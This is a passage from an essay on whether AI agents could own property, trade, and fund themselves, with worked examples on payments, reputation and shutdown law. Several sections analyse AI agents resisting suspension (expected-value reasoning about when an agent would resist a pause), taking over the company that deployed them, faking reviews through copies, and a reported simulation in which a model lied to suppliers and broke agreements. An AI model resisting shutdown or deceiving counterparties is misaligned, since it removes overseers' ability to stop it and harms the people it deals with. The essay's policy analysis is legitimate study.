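If Ana's agent earns 900 dollars from a print job and does 300 dollars of damage, she gets both the income and the debt under attribution. If the agent were a separate legal person, she might be able to take the 900 dollars as a shareholder or supplier and leave the debt with the agent. This risk is the strongest practical argument for attribution, and it doesn't depend on whether the agent is conscious or could be dangerous.

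People can fund an agent without letting it own anything. American states allow trusts for the care of pets, in which a human trustee holds money and spends it on the animal. Legislators could allow a similar trust for an agent that someone wanted to keep running. The trustee would own the money, pay the server bills and be able to stop paying.

Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations would make attribution easier. They want humans to keep control of AI systems. They also want AIs registered and their decisions readable by humans in court, so that nobody can use an AI as a shield against liability. A victim could look up who was responsible for the agent, and a judge could examine why it acted. The register would need a rule to stop people who can't pay claims from signing for thousands of agents for a fee. Making decisions readable would be harder, because a log can record every payment, but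 the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused it to pay.

Alexander and colleagues think responsibility will become harder to attribute as AI systems become more autonomous. Some scholars already see a "responsibility gap" between who is legally responsible and who people think should be. An owner may have chosen a reputable agent, watched it carefully and still been unable to foresee what it did. The law could make her pay anyway, as it does with some animals, but she might then reasonably refuse to use agents at all. People may also want to leave money to a companion robot, marry it or set it free, which they can't do with an object. A trust could handle the inheritance, but it couldn't allow people to marry or free the robot.

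Treating AIs as objects could also turn out to be a serious wrong. *The Full Rights Dilemma* imagines an AI that costs ten dollars a month to sustain, whose owner deletes it, reasoning that it is probably not conscious. The paper argues that uncertainty would excuse this only in part. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs that deserve moral consideration, avoiding both mistreatment and loss of control will be extremely difficult. Hoel and Aguirre propose preventing the problem by building "qualiaphobic" networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. That would weaken AIs' moral claim to property, but it requires a reliable theory of what makes a network conscious, and scientists have not agreed on one.

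### When the owner disappears

A court needs somebody to whom it can attribute the agent's acts. If Ana dies, her agent, its servers and its tokens pass to her heirs, just as her van does. If a company owns the agent and dissolves, the agent goes to whoever is entitled to the company's remaining assets. In England, assets a company still holds when it dissolves pass to the Crown.

Sometimes nobody will know who owns an agent. Courts can then hear a case against the object itself, called an action *in rem*. Alexander and colleagues cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, from 1828, and a 1941 case over packages of "Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". The procedure let the court decide who could take possession of the wine without making the wine a legal person, and the ruling bound everyone with an interest in it, including owners who never appeared. A court could deal with an ownerless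 agent in the same way. It could seize the server, publish a notice, wait for claims, and then sell the server to compensate victims or order its destruction.

Deliberate abandonment is harder to handle. In common law, the next person to take possession of an abandoned object can generally become its owner. This works well for a chair on the pavement, but the first person to obtain an abandoned agent's key might get a profitable business. An owner who expected a large claim would also have a reason to announce that she had abandoned the agent. Legislators could remove that reason by keeping the last registered owner liable until someone else registers.

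These rules all depend on a court being able to reach the property. A court can easily reach a server in a warehouse, but tokens are harder because a court without the key may have to rely on the issuer to freeze them. If an agent moves every week between rented computers in different countries, a court may have nothing to seize even when it knows which rule applies.

### Suspension instead of deletion

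Alexander and Simon address the fear that AI rights would outlaw an off-switch. They attribute this fear to Harari, Suleyman and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. They ask what the law should do if AIs that qualify as persons come to exist. They don't advocate building such AIs, and they don't think current language models qualify.

Some writers distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys an AI, from an off-switch, which stops it but preserves its weights and its state (the information it is working with at that moment). They assume that an AI that qualified as a natural person would have a fundamental right to continue existing, so deleting it would violate that right. Suspending it would restrict only its liberty, as governments already do to people to protect the public, through quarantine, detention before trial and compulsory psychiatric treatment. Suspension might even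 be milder than these, because a detained person loses part of her life, while a suspended AI could resume exactly where it stopped.

Alexander and Simon argue that an AI's property rights would not prevent its suspension, because fundamental rights, including people's right to life, rank above property rights. A court would check that the restriction served a legitimate purpose and went no further than necessary. Alexander and Simon also argue that an AI with rights might cooperate with its suspension, whereas one that expects deletion would have strong reason to resist.

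Dissolving a company doesn't stop the AI agent that runs it, so the state needs more than its power to dissolve the companies it creates, which some consider sufficient. That power also has limits. After the Supreme Court protected a college's charter from the New Hampshire legislature in 1819, states began to reserve in advance the power to change or repeal charters. Any law that created AI-run companies would need a similar clause and a separate power to stop the software.

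The reply also depends on which rights an AI receives. Sekatskaya would protect AIs from any interference by humans or other artificial systems to which they don't consent. Suspending an agent against its will would violate that right, even if officials carefully saved its weights. Alexander and Simon's proposal avoids this conflict because it allows liberty to be restricted. It also makes moral alignment a condition of natural personhood, so systems that are essentially unalignable would probably have no personal rights to balance. Salib and Goldstein want property rights for misaligned systems in particular, and those systems would not meet that condition.

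### An urgent shutdown

Suppose an agent owns 200 servers, 120 in rented space in Virginia and 80 in Singapore, and it starts breaking into a hospital's network.

Due process would not necessarily cause a delay. In 1908, the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy, without a prior hearing, poultry that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. An attack on a hospital is at least as urgent, and cutting the power to a computer is easier to reverse than destroying food. Officials in Virginia could probably order the data centre to cut the power at once and hold a hearing within days.

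Preserving the agent is harder. Its weights are on disk and would survive a power cut, but anything it held only in working memory would be lost. Copying that memory first might take forty minutes, during which the attack would continue. Officials would understandably cut the power immediately, and the suspension would be only partly reversible. A law could limit the loss to at most an hour of work by requiring the agent to save its state every hour.

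The order would have no force in Singapore, so the remaining 80 servers could carry on the attack until the authorities there agreed to act. If the agent had bought its own building and generator, officials would also have to get inside. Alexander and Simon show that the law could authorise a shutdown in such a case, but that would be of little use if the agent owned and guarded the only switch.

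If an agent owned its computing power, the state might also have to compensate it for a mistaken suspension, which could discourage officials from acting. Suppose an agent earns two million dollars a day, and officials want to suspend it for thirty days because they see a 5 per cent chance that it will cause a billion dollars of harm. Suspension would prevent 50 million dollars of harm on average. But if the state had to repay the lost income whenever the suspicion proved false, it should expect to pay 95 per cent of 60 million dollars, or 57 million, so a government that considered only these sums would leave the agent running. If the agent earned two thousand dollars a day, the expected compensation would be only 57,000 dollars, and the government would suspend it. Courts often deny compensation when officials act to prevent immediate danger, but a legislature could remove the doubt by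 making uncompensated emergency suspension a condition of owning computing power.

Someone then has to decide whether to switch the agent back on. If investigators find that it did attack the hospital and nobody knows how to correct its goals, they will probably leave it off indefinitely. Its weights would still exist, so its fundamental right would be intact under Alexander and Simon's definition, but the agent may consider this hardly better than deletion. An agent that expected never to resume would have little reason to cooperate with the shutdown. A fixed review date would help only if the agent thought it had a real chance of release, and that chance should be smaller for more dangerous agents.

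A legislature that wanted agents to own computers and remain stoppable would therefore have to settle how to stop them before it granted title. It could require that a human-run company host the servers, that the host be able to cut the power without the agent's help, and that every country where the agent kept a copy agree to honour an emergency order. The agent would then own its computers much as a restaurant owns its kitchen, which a health inspector can close the same day.

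## What agents would need in order to trade

An agent that owned its computers would still have to buy electricity, data and repairs. Sellers would want to know who was buying, whether they would be paid and what they could do if the deal went wrong. People rely on names, banks and courts for this. An agent with a principal can use the principal's name and access to banks and courts, but an agent without one would need substitutes.

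Suppose Ana wants to advertise her print shop by post. Her agent finds a list of 10,000 local business addresses for $40. The seller, also an AI agent, describes the list as cleaned, meaning it contains no duplicates or closed firms, but 3,000 of the addresses are bad. The table compares what the purchase would depend on if the agent were buying for Ana and if it had no principal.

| What trade requires | The agent buys for Ana | The agent has no principal |
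|---|---|---|
| Identity | Ana's name | A cryptographic key that the agent made for itself |
| Money | Ana's card, or a wallet with limits that she sets | Tokens that only the agent can move |
| Enforceable agreement | A contract that binds Ana | Code that pays out when set conditions are met |
| Reputation | A record in Ana's name | A record attached to the key |
| Bond or insurance | Ana's assets and her insurance policy | Tokens that the agent locks up in advance |
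| Dispute settlement | The card issuer, the marketplace or a court | An arbiter named in the code |

### Who is on the other side

Governments had to invent much of what people now use as identity, such as surnames and citizen registers, and agents have no comparable register. Hadfield and Koh write that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects to make them easier to tax and conscript, and that in Athens only registered citizens could own land or use the courts.

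*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity ties each action to a human who can answer for it, while thick identity tells agents apart so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. In the paper's opening story, a user accepts an agent's offer to speed up his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

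Arbel and colleagues propose as a remedy the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It resembles Delaware's AIC, except that an action counts as the company's only if it carries the company's digital certificate. Anyone with full use of the certificate can spend the company's money, so an AI manager has reason to share it only with AIs that have the same goals. Companies that share it carelessly should lose their money and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals. That may be true in the long run, but a badly organised company could sell many bad address lists before it failed.

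Ana needs only thin identity for her 40-dollar purchase. She has to know which firm to ask for a refund, but not which copy of the seller compiled the list. If no firm is responsible for the seller, she can identify it only by its key. The key proves that whoever signed today has the same secret as whoever signed last month, but the software using it may have changed completely.

### Paying for the list

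Agents can pay through x402, a protocol named after the web's old status code for "payment required". When Ana's agent requests the list, the seller's server replies with a price. x402's *Exact* describes a fixed-price scheme in which the agent signs permission to transfer exactly that amount. The server usually passes the signed permission to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits the transfer to the blockchain. The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. For some payments, Circle, which issues a stablecoin, also supports an "upto" scheme in which the buyer signs for a maximum amount.

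x402's *Exact Scheme* lists the checks. The signature must be valid, the buyer must have enough tokens, the amount must cover the price, and the permission must be unused and within its time limit. None of these checks establishes that a person approved the purchase or that the addresses are any good.

The permission covers a single transfer of a specific amount, as Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* explains, so a dishonest seller can't use it to take more. But the agent can sign again, so if Ana gave it 500 dollars and no other limit, it could buy twelve bad lists. A limit on total spending has to come from the wallet. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes programmable wallets that cap daily spending, allow only certain purchases or require someone's approval. The agent has delegated authority if Ana controls those rules, but if the agent controls them, it can change them whenever it likes.

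Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, emphasizes proving what a human approved. A user who is present for the purchase signs a "mandate" for particular goods at a particular price. A user who won't be present signs one beforehand with conditions, such as a maximum price. The merchant can then show that the agent had permission if the user later denies wanting the purchase.

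AP2 supports cards and other payment methods, and the method largely determines who can reverse a purchase. If Ana paid by card, she could ask her card issuer to take back the 40 dollars because the goods were not as described. Neither she nor the facilitator can reverse a completed stablecoin transfer, so the seller would have to return the money in a new payment.

Paying in tokens makes very small payments practical. Xu puts the minimum card fee at about 30 cents plus a percentage, while fees on some blockchain networks are fractions of a cent. Ana's agent could therefore buy ten randomly chosen addresses for four cents and check them before buying the rest. With 30 per cent of the list bad, the chance that all ten would be good is under 3 per cent. The check works only if the seller can't choose which ten to send.

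### When the addresses turn out to be bad

Ana's agent skipped the sample, and she mailed 10,000 flyers at 50 cents each. She wasted $1,500 in postage on bad addresses, far more than the price of the list.

Legal title matters here because if the seller had copied the list from a firm with legal rights in it, that firm might be able to stop Ana from using it even though she paid. Title and contract also determine who can complain. Ana has a claim over the 3,000 errors because the contract is hers. An agent without a principal might notice the same errors, but it would have no claim that a court could hear.

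Escrow could have protected the 40 dollars. In Xu's design, the buyer's agent deposits the price in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases the money when set conditions are met. This works well when a computer can verify the result, as with some calculations. A program can also count the rows in Ana's list and find exact duplicates, but it can't check whether a bakery has closed. Xu calls this a new version of the "oracle problem", the difficulty of getting reliable facts about the world onto a blockchain, and considers it unsolved.

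The contract could instead give Ana three days to object. But she could then copy the list, object falsely and get her money back, because a buyer can't really return data. Escrow determines who holds the money during a dispute, but somebody still has to decide who is right. A marketplace could pay someone to phone twenty of the businesses, though the calls might cost more than the list.

A court matters most for recovering the postage. If a firm runs the seller's agent, Ana can sue the firm. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that agency law, employers' liability and the rules on electronic contracts already attribute an AI agent's conduct to people in this way. She might still lose, because sellers often exclude liability for losses beyond the price. If nobody runs the seller's agent, she has no one to sue, although a court might be able to reach any tokens still in escrow.

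Few people would go to court over just 40 dollars. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make contracts cheaper to enforce but also to congest markets. Both effects could extend to disputes. If filing a claim costs Ana's agent only a few cents, other buyers' agents could file claims just to avoid paying for their lists, and the volume of claims could cause congestion.

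### What keeps a seller honest

When courts are too expensive, a seller's main reason to be honest is often the value of its reputation. Suppose a seller prepares a new list for each customer and spends 25 dollars cleaning it. With a good reputation, it can charge 40 dollars per list. A newcomer can charge only 30 dollars each for its first 50 lists, so a seller that ruins its reputation and starts over loses 500 dollars.

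If the first complaints appear after ten sales, the seller saves 250 dollars by not cleaning the lists, which is less than the cost of a new name, so it does better to be honest. But an agent might sell a thousand lists in an hour, before any buyer had checked one, and save 25,000 dollars. Deterring this would require newcomers to lose 500 dollars on each of their first 50 sales of a 40-dollar product. Honest newcomers would face the same losses, so none would enter the market.

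*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a proof that when anyone can freely take a new name, no arrangement does better than making newcomers pay dues. The Nakamoto Institute's *Negative Reputations* argues that people discard a pseudonym once it is worth less than a new one. Escrow helps because a seller gains little from a thousand quick sales if the money stays locked until buyers have checked what they bought.

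A seller might also keep its name and erase the bad reviews. Pei's *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2024) models a trader who can delete evidence of its own actions at a low cost. The trader can earn a great deal once it has a long enough good record. But if it expects to trade for long enough, its lifetime payoff is close to the worst that others could impose on it, so its reputation is worth almost nothing overall. This is discouraging for agents that could run for decades and have access to their own logs, and the obvious precaution is to have someone else keep the record.

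Hadfield and Koh point out that permanent records have drawbacks too. An agent that broke one contract by accident might never find work again, and buyers might concentrate on a few agents with long histories.

### Copies, swapped parts and invented customers

Reputation normally depends on a name belonging to one continuing trader. According to Hu and colleagues, it works only if the rated party keeps its identity, behaves consistently, meets others repeatedly and minds losing its good name. New identities must also be hard to obtain, records must last, and other people must be able to see what the party does and learn from what happens to it.

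Language-model agents can fail to meet most of these conditions. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and its operator can quickly replace any of them. If the record is tied to the key, it survives even when all of these have been replaced. Xu suggests using secure hardware to certify exactly which code an agent is running. The record could then be tied to the code, but a seller would have to start a new record after every software update.

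Copying an honest agent may do no harm, and a buyer might reasonably trust an identical copy more than a human apprentice. But copies are hard to punish. If each of a thousand copies has its own record, one can cheat and disappear with little effect on the others, while if they share a record, a single hacked copy can ruin the reputation of all of them. A shared record also gives the copies a reason to watch one another, but only if they care about the same thing.

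Copies can also pose as customers. A seller could buy its own list a hundred times with the same 40 dollars and give itself a hundred excellent reviews, for less than a dollar in fees. The blockchain would record all hundred payments correctly. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that no useful reputation formula can resist such tricks if it treats every name alike. The formula has to give more weight to names that somebody already trusts, such as those of registered companies.

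They conclude that reputation can't govern such agents and that rules should constrain what the agents do before they cause harm. But they go too far in tracing all the conditions for reputation to having a body. Companies don't have bodies either, yet a bakery can replace its entire staff and keep its reputation, because its owner would lose money if the bread got worse. Ana can support an agent's reputation in the same way if the record is in her name and she can't easily get a new one. Their argument is much stronger for an agent with no principal.

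A bond can protect buyers even if the seller doesn't care about its reputation. Before trading, the seller locks up 200 dollars, which an arbiter can use to pay disappointed buyers. That would cover Ana's 40 dollars and some of her postage. But if the seller cheated a thousand people at once, each would get 20 cents, so the bond has to grow with the number of unfinished sales.

Xu would also let agents pledge their reputations as collateral, but this is less useful to Ana because the seller's loss of reputation doesn't compensate her. Insurance could pay her, and Xu would base premiums partly on an agent's past performance. An insurer can look up Ana's earlier claims, but an agent that changes its key may appear to have none.

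Bonds are also meant to deter misconduct, but like fines, they deter only an agent that wants to keep its money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't value money by default. A bond still pays the buyer even if it fails to deter the agent.

### Why an agent might accept a pause

If an agent values its record, the record might help people stop it safely. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), Wulf Kaal, a law professor at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, argues that an agent may prefer a temporary pause to resistance if it can keep its record and whatever it needs to resume, and if it would lose the record by resisting and getting caught. He does not decide whether agents should have rights.

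Suppose an agent's record and all the work that can wait are worth 1,000 dollars to it. Officials want to pause it for a week, which would cost it 100 dollars of urgent work. If it resists, there is a 30 per cent chance that they catch it and it loses everything. Otherwise it keeps the full 1,100 dollars. Resisting is worth 770 dollars on average and accepting is worth 1,000, so it accepts.

Kaal's conditions for failure show up when the numbers change:

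- If the agent sees a 25 per cent chance that someone will wrongly destroy its record during the pause, accepting is worth 750 dollars, and it resists.
- If the pause has no end date and the agent thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of ever resuming, accepting is worth 600 dollars, and it resists.
- If 2,000 dollars of its work is urgent, resisting is worth 2,100 dollars, and it resists even a short and perfectly safe pause.

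A high risk of wrongful destruction also makes the record less effective at preventing misconduct, because an agent that expects to lose its reputation anyway has less reason to protect it. Kaal therefore thinks it matters who can prevent the destruction. The person who orders the pause shouldn't hold the only copy of the record, especially if that person would profit from the agent's disappearance. A blockchain could preserve the record, but the record would be useless if the agent's weights or key were gone.

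The argument is plausible only for the narrow set of agents that care about future business, have few urgent goals, and face a real chance of getting caught. An agent with a hidden copy and a new name has much less to lose. Training an agent to value its record might also backfire. *Governing AI Agents* warns that an agent designed to value its own freedom could resist shutdown, and one that valued its record could have a reason to hide its mistakes.

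### Four designs for letting agents in

Several proposals combine these mechanisms into a larger system. Hadfield and Koh survey the legal institutions that agents would need, while Xu tries to replace many of those institutions with code. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) covers agents that operate a person's existing accounts. In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat asks how much access to the human economy each agent should have.

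| | Who answers for the agent | What lets it trade | Who can shut it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Koh | A registered human or company, or the agent with its own assets | Registration, and perhaps a licence | Courts and regulators |
| Xu | A human sponsor at first, later insurance and the agent's stake | A key that it makes for itself | Designated safety bodies with emergency controls |
| Zhang and Xu | The account holder | The account holder's permission and a certificate | The account holder, or the platform if the agent isn't certified |
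| Donnat | Depends on the legal rules chosen | Verified facts about how it works | Whoever controls each kind of access |

Hadfield and Koh think agents will need to be registered, but they leave open whether a registered human should answer for everything an agent does or people should be able to sue the agent itself. Suing an agent works only if it has assets that a court can seize.

Agents would need the least permission to enter Xu's system. An agent could make a key, earn tokens and rent computing power without a bank or a passport. But Xu also wants auditors to certify agents, safety bodies to halt dangerous ones, and spending rules that might let an agent buy computing power but not human labour. Someone has to appoint the auditors and safety bodies, and an agent that could trade elsewhere without a certificate would have little reason to obey them. Xu's proposal therefore depends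 on human institutions much more than its opening suggests.

Zhang and Xu's proposal is the narrowest. They ask whether a user who can already search a marketplace and buy things through her account may let an agent do the same. The agent would get no rights of its own and could do only what she was allowed to do herself, and she could withdraw her permission at any time. They use disputes between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, and between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, to show why the answer may vary. A shopping agent mostly saves its user time, but an agent in a messaging account also reads messages from people who never agreed to that.

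Zhang and Xu argue that a marketplace's power to block agents can deter developers from investing in them. Suppose it costs a developer 6 million dollars to make its agent work well on one marketplace, and the agent would then create 10 million dollars of value. Once the money is spent, the marketplace can threaten to block the agent unless it gets half. That would leave the developer with 5 million, less than it spent, so it never builds the agent. If users had an absolute right to delegate, the developer would build it but might spend too little on safety, because some of the harm would fall on other people. Zhang and Xu would therefore protect only agents that meet standards for security, privacy and record-keeping. Their simulations support this compromise, but they present them as illustrations, not estimates of the effects in any real dispute. If a marketplace wrote the standards, it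 could use them to exclude its rivals' agents again.

Donnat's proposal covers more of the economy. It develops an idea from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), in which Tomasev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that human and AI economies could become closely connected without anyone planning it. Donnat divides the boundary between the two economies into six gates: law, finance, digital services, physical infrastructure, scarce resources such as computing power, and the labour market. Each gate could be open to some agents and closed to others, depending on how independently an agent plans, acts, learns or directs other agents.

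Looking at the gates together matters because several harmless changes can add up. In one of Donnat's examples, a firm's trading agent may buy only shares, within fixed limits. The firm then removes the limits and lets it trade derivatives, but people must still sign the contracts. Later, for unrelated reasons, the law lets automated entities make binding commitments, and clearing houses accept their trades directly. The agent can now run up large obligations faster than anyone can review them, although no single decision was meant to allow that.

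In a more extreme example, an agent creates many subordinate agents, earns money through them, borrows more and buys a majority of the company that deployed it. It then sets the company's goals, although the company was supposed to set the agent's. Donnat would prevent this by requiring a human's approval before any agent that can create others gets credit or buys shares. Such an agent could still make ordinary payments, such as 40 dollars for a list of addresses.

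This rule would restrict the most dangerous agents without stopping everyday trade, but it depends on knowing what an agent can do. Donnat acknowledges that agents might misrepresent themselves, and that nobody has yet turned descriptions such as "high autonomy" into something a bank could test. An agent might also pass the test honestly and get a new tool the next day, so the bank would have to check again before each large loan. It would also need the power to refuse such a loan to an agent that had always paid its debts.

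## Whether an agent can earn enough by work to pay its own costs

An agent that could open a wallet, post a bond and satisfy a bank would still need to sell something for more than it spends. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists five costs that a self-funding agent's expected revenue must cover over some period, such as a week:

- inference, the computing that a model uses to read and produce text
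- tools, meaning outside services that charge for each use
- hosting, the rent for servers and storage
- transaction fees on payments
- retries, the money lost on attempts that fail

One agent in the paper published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A different system, the model MiniMax M2.5, costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 for a week without breaks. An agent with that income and that cost would have about $32 left. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

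| | Weekly income | Weekly cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two reported figures | $200 | $168 | $32 |
| One attempt in six fails and the agent repeats it | $200 | $202 | −$2 |
| A tool charges 2 cents per post | $200 | $208 | −$8 |
| Readers or advertisers pay a fifth less | $160 | $168 | −$8 |

Each post earns only ten cents, so a two-cent fee takes a fifth of the revenue. The margin could grow, though, because inference is getting cheaper. If inference cost 50 cents an hour, the agent would keep $116 a week, but other people's agents could also publish at that cost and compete for the same readers.

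The condition is about averages, so an agent can meet it and still run out of money. Suppose it earns $400 in half of its weeks and nothing in the others, which averages $200 a week. If it starts with $168 and earns nothing in the first week, it can't pay for the second. Qu and colleagues therefore expect such an agent to keep a reserve. They also think there is little evidence so far that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions, partly because few benchmarks measure both what an agent earns and what it costs.

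### Freelance projects

Apart from trading, an agent's most obvious source of income is freelance work delivered online. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The agents received the same briefs and files as the professionals. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

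At first, the best agent's work passed on only 2.5 per cent of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent less than a year later. This figure may already understate what agents can do, because the leaderboard has no result for Claude Opus 5, a newer model.

No client paid the agents, but Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the original work cost an average of $632.60 per project, with a median of $200. The table below estimates what each agent would earn per project if clients paid only for work they accepted. Each estimate is the average cost multiplied by the agent's pass rate. The last column is the most that the testers let each agent spend on a project.

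| Agent | Share of projects accepted | Expected income per project | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

On these figures, Opus 4.8 would earn slightly more than its spending limit. The Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them, so Fable 5 may have covered its actual spending too. The calculation assumes that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. Their pass rates give some support for this, since they didn't fall on projects that had taken people longer. On jobs at the median price, though, Fable 5's expected earnings would be only about $32 per attempt.

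This is the best evidence that an agent could soon cover its costs with freelance work, but a freelancer does more than the index tests. Somebody chose these projects, checked that the briefs were complete and handed over the files. The index leaves out work that requires direct contact with clients, and a self-employed agent would have to find clients, answer their questions and revise the work. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, that even high scores on benchmark tasks like these wouldn't show that AI could do a job from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

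An agent that disappointed five clients in six would also soon run out of clients. It could submit only its good work if it could tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. The judge approved 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.25 per cent. Even if the judge approved every project that people did, about two-thirds of its approvals would have failed with a human client. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A reviewer had to open the model and look at its geometry to find the problem.

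The agent might do better to specialise. Scale AI found that the early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But other people's agents can do those jobs too, and competition tends to push the price towards the cost of running an agent. The index's prices for human work would then be a poor guide to what an agent could charge.

There are already signs of this on Upwork, where contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90 per cent in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13 per cent (Upwork, 2026). These figures imply that total spending on such work rose by about 65 per cent. A 13 per cent fall in revenue would leave the blogging agent with $6 a week after costs, instead of $32.

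*Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. According to the article, demand fell by about 7 per cent in the categories most exposed to chatbots. A freelancer's education, work history and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. That could help an agent with no CV win its first job, but it would have to charge a low rate.

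### Shops in simulation and in San Francisco

Running a business could pay better than freelancing because the owner keeps the profit. Most of the evidence comes from one start-up, Andon Labs, whose benchmark Vending-Bench tests agents on a simulated vending machine. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent spends a simulated year buying stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The agent's score is the average of five such years.

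In the test described in *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine. Its instructions price its output at $100 per million tokens (word fragments). An agent produces 60 to 100 million tokens in a run, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at that price, compared with $730 for the machine over the whole year.

In a competitive version of the simulation, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at 11,182 simulated dollars. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that the model also lied to its suppliers and broke 11 agreements with its competitors. A real shop that behaved like this might lose its suppliers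 or be taken to court for fixing prices, so the result probably overstates what the same conduct would earn outside the simulation.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with real money. The first phase lasted a month, according to Futurism. Under the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius lost money, partly because Anthropic's staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss.

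The second phase went much better. Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent a record of what it had paid for each item. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by December, when the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. One of the most effective changes was to make the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for each one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds.

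Even then the agents needed what Anthropic calls "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to check each purchase. Staff also stopped the agents from signing an illegal contract for onion futures and from offering a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic doesn't say whether the profits account for the cost of running the models or of this help. The customers were mostly Anthropic's own employees, who were unusually keen on the experiment and sometimes tried to cheat the agents.

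*AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스* (유, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' real vending machines were profitable by the end of 2025. The company then moved on to a shop and a café, and neither was profitable at the end of November 2026.

The shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After about five months the shop had taken in around $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Andon Labs' bill from Anthropic for the AI was also about $20,000, so running the agent cost about as much as the shop took in. The lease costs $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, and wages and stock are extra.

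Luna had $61,186 of its $100,000 left, according to the newsletter LobsterBlog. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was "down $62,000", but that appears to be the amount left rather than the amount spent. The balance fell by about $39,000, which isn't quite the loss, because some of the money may have bought goods that are still on the shelves and Andon Labs seems to have paid the AI bill separately. If it did, the total cash cost was nearer $59,000.

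Luna made some expensive mistakes. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and it approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. The shop lost money and so couldn't cover Luna's costs, but we can't tell from the loss how much worse Luna did than a person would have. New shops often lose money at first, and Andon Labs didn't give a human manager the same budget and lease for comparison.

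Luna also had human help in managing the store. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and that an automatic system alerts the company when Luna breaks its rules. According to etailment, the company also stepped in several times over employment law. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit.

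*On Running a Real Business*, a statement in the agent's name, gives a more flattering account. It claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to its human "Board" for problems such as a broken checkout tool. The two accounts can both be true, since an agent can order greeting cards without help and still depend on a person to fix the checkout that the shop needs to earn any income.

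A purely digital business would have no lease and no shelves to stock. Andon Labs reportedly thinks software businesses have a better chance, and it has opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform on which outsiders can hand a business to its agents. It has promised the most promising projects free tokens to get started. A project that needs this subsidy to stay open isn't yet self-funding.

### How Truth Terminal got rich

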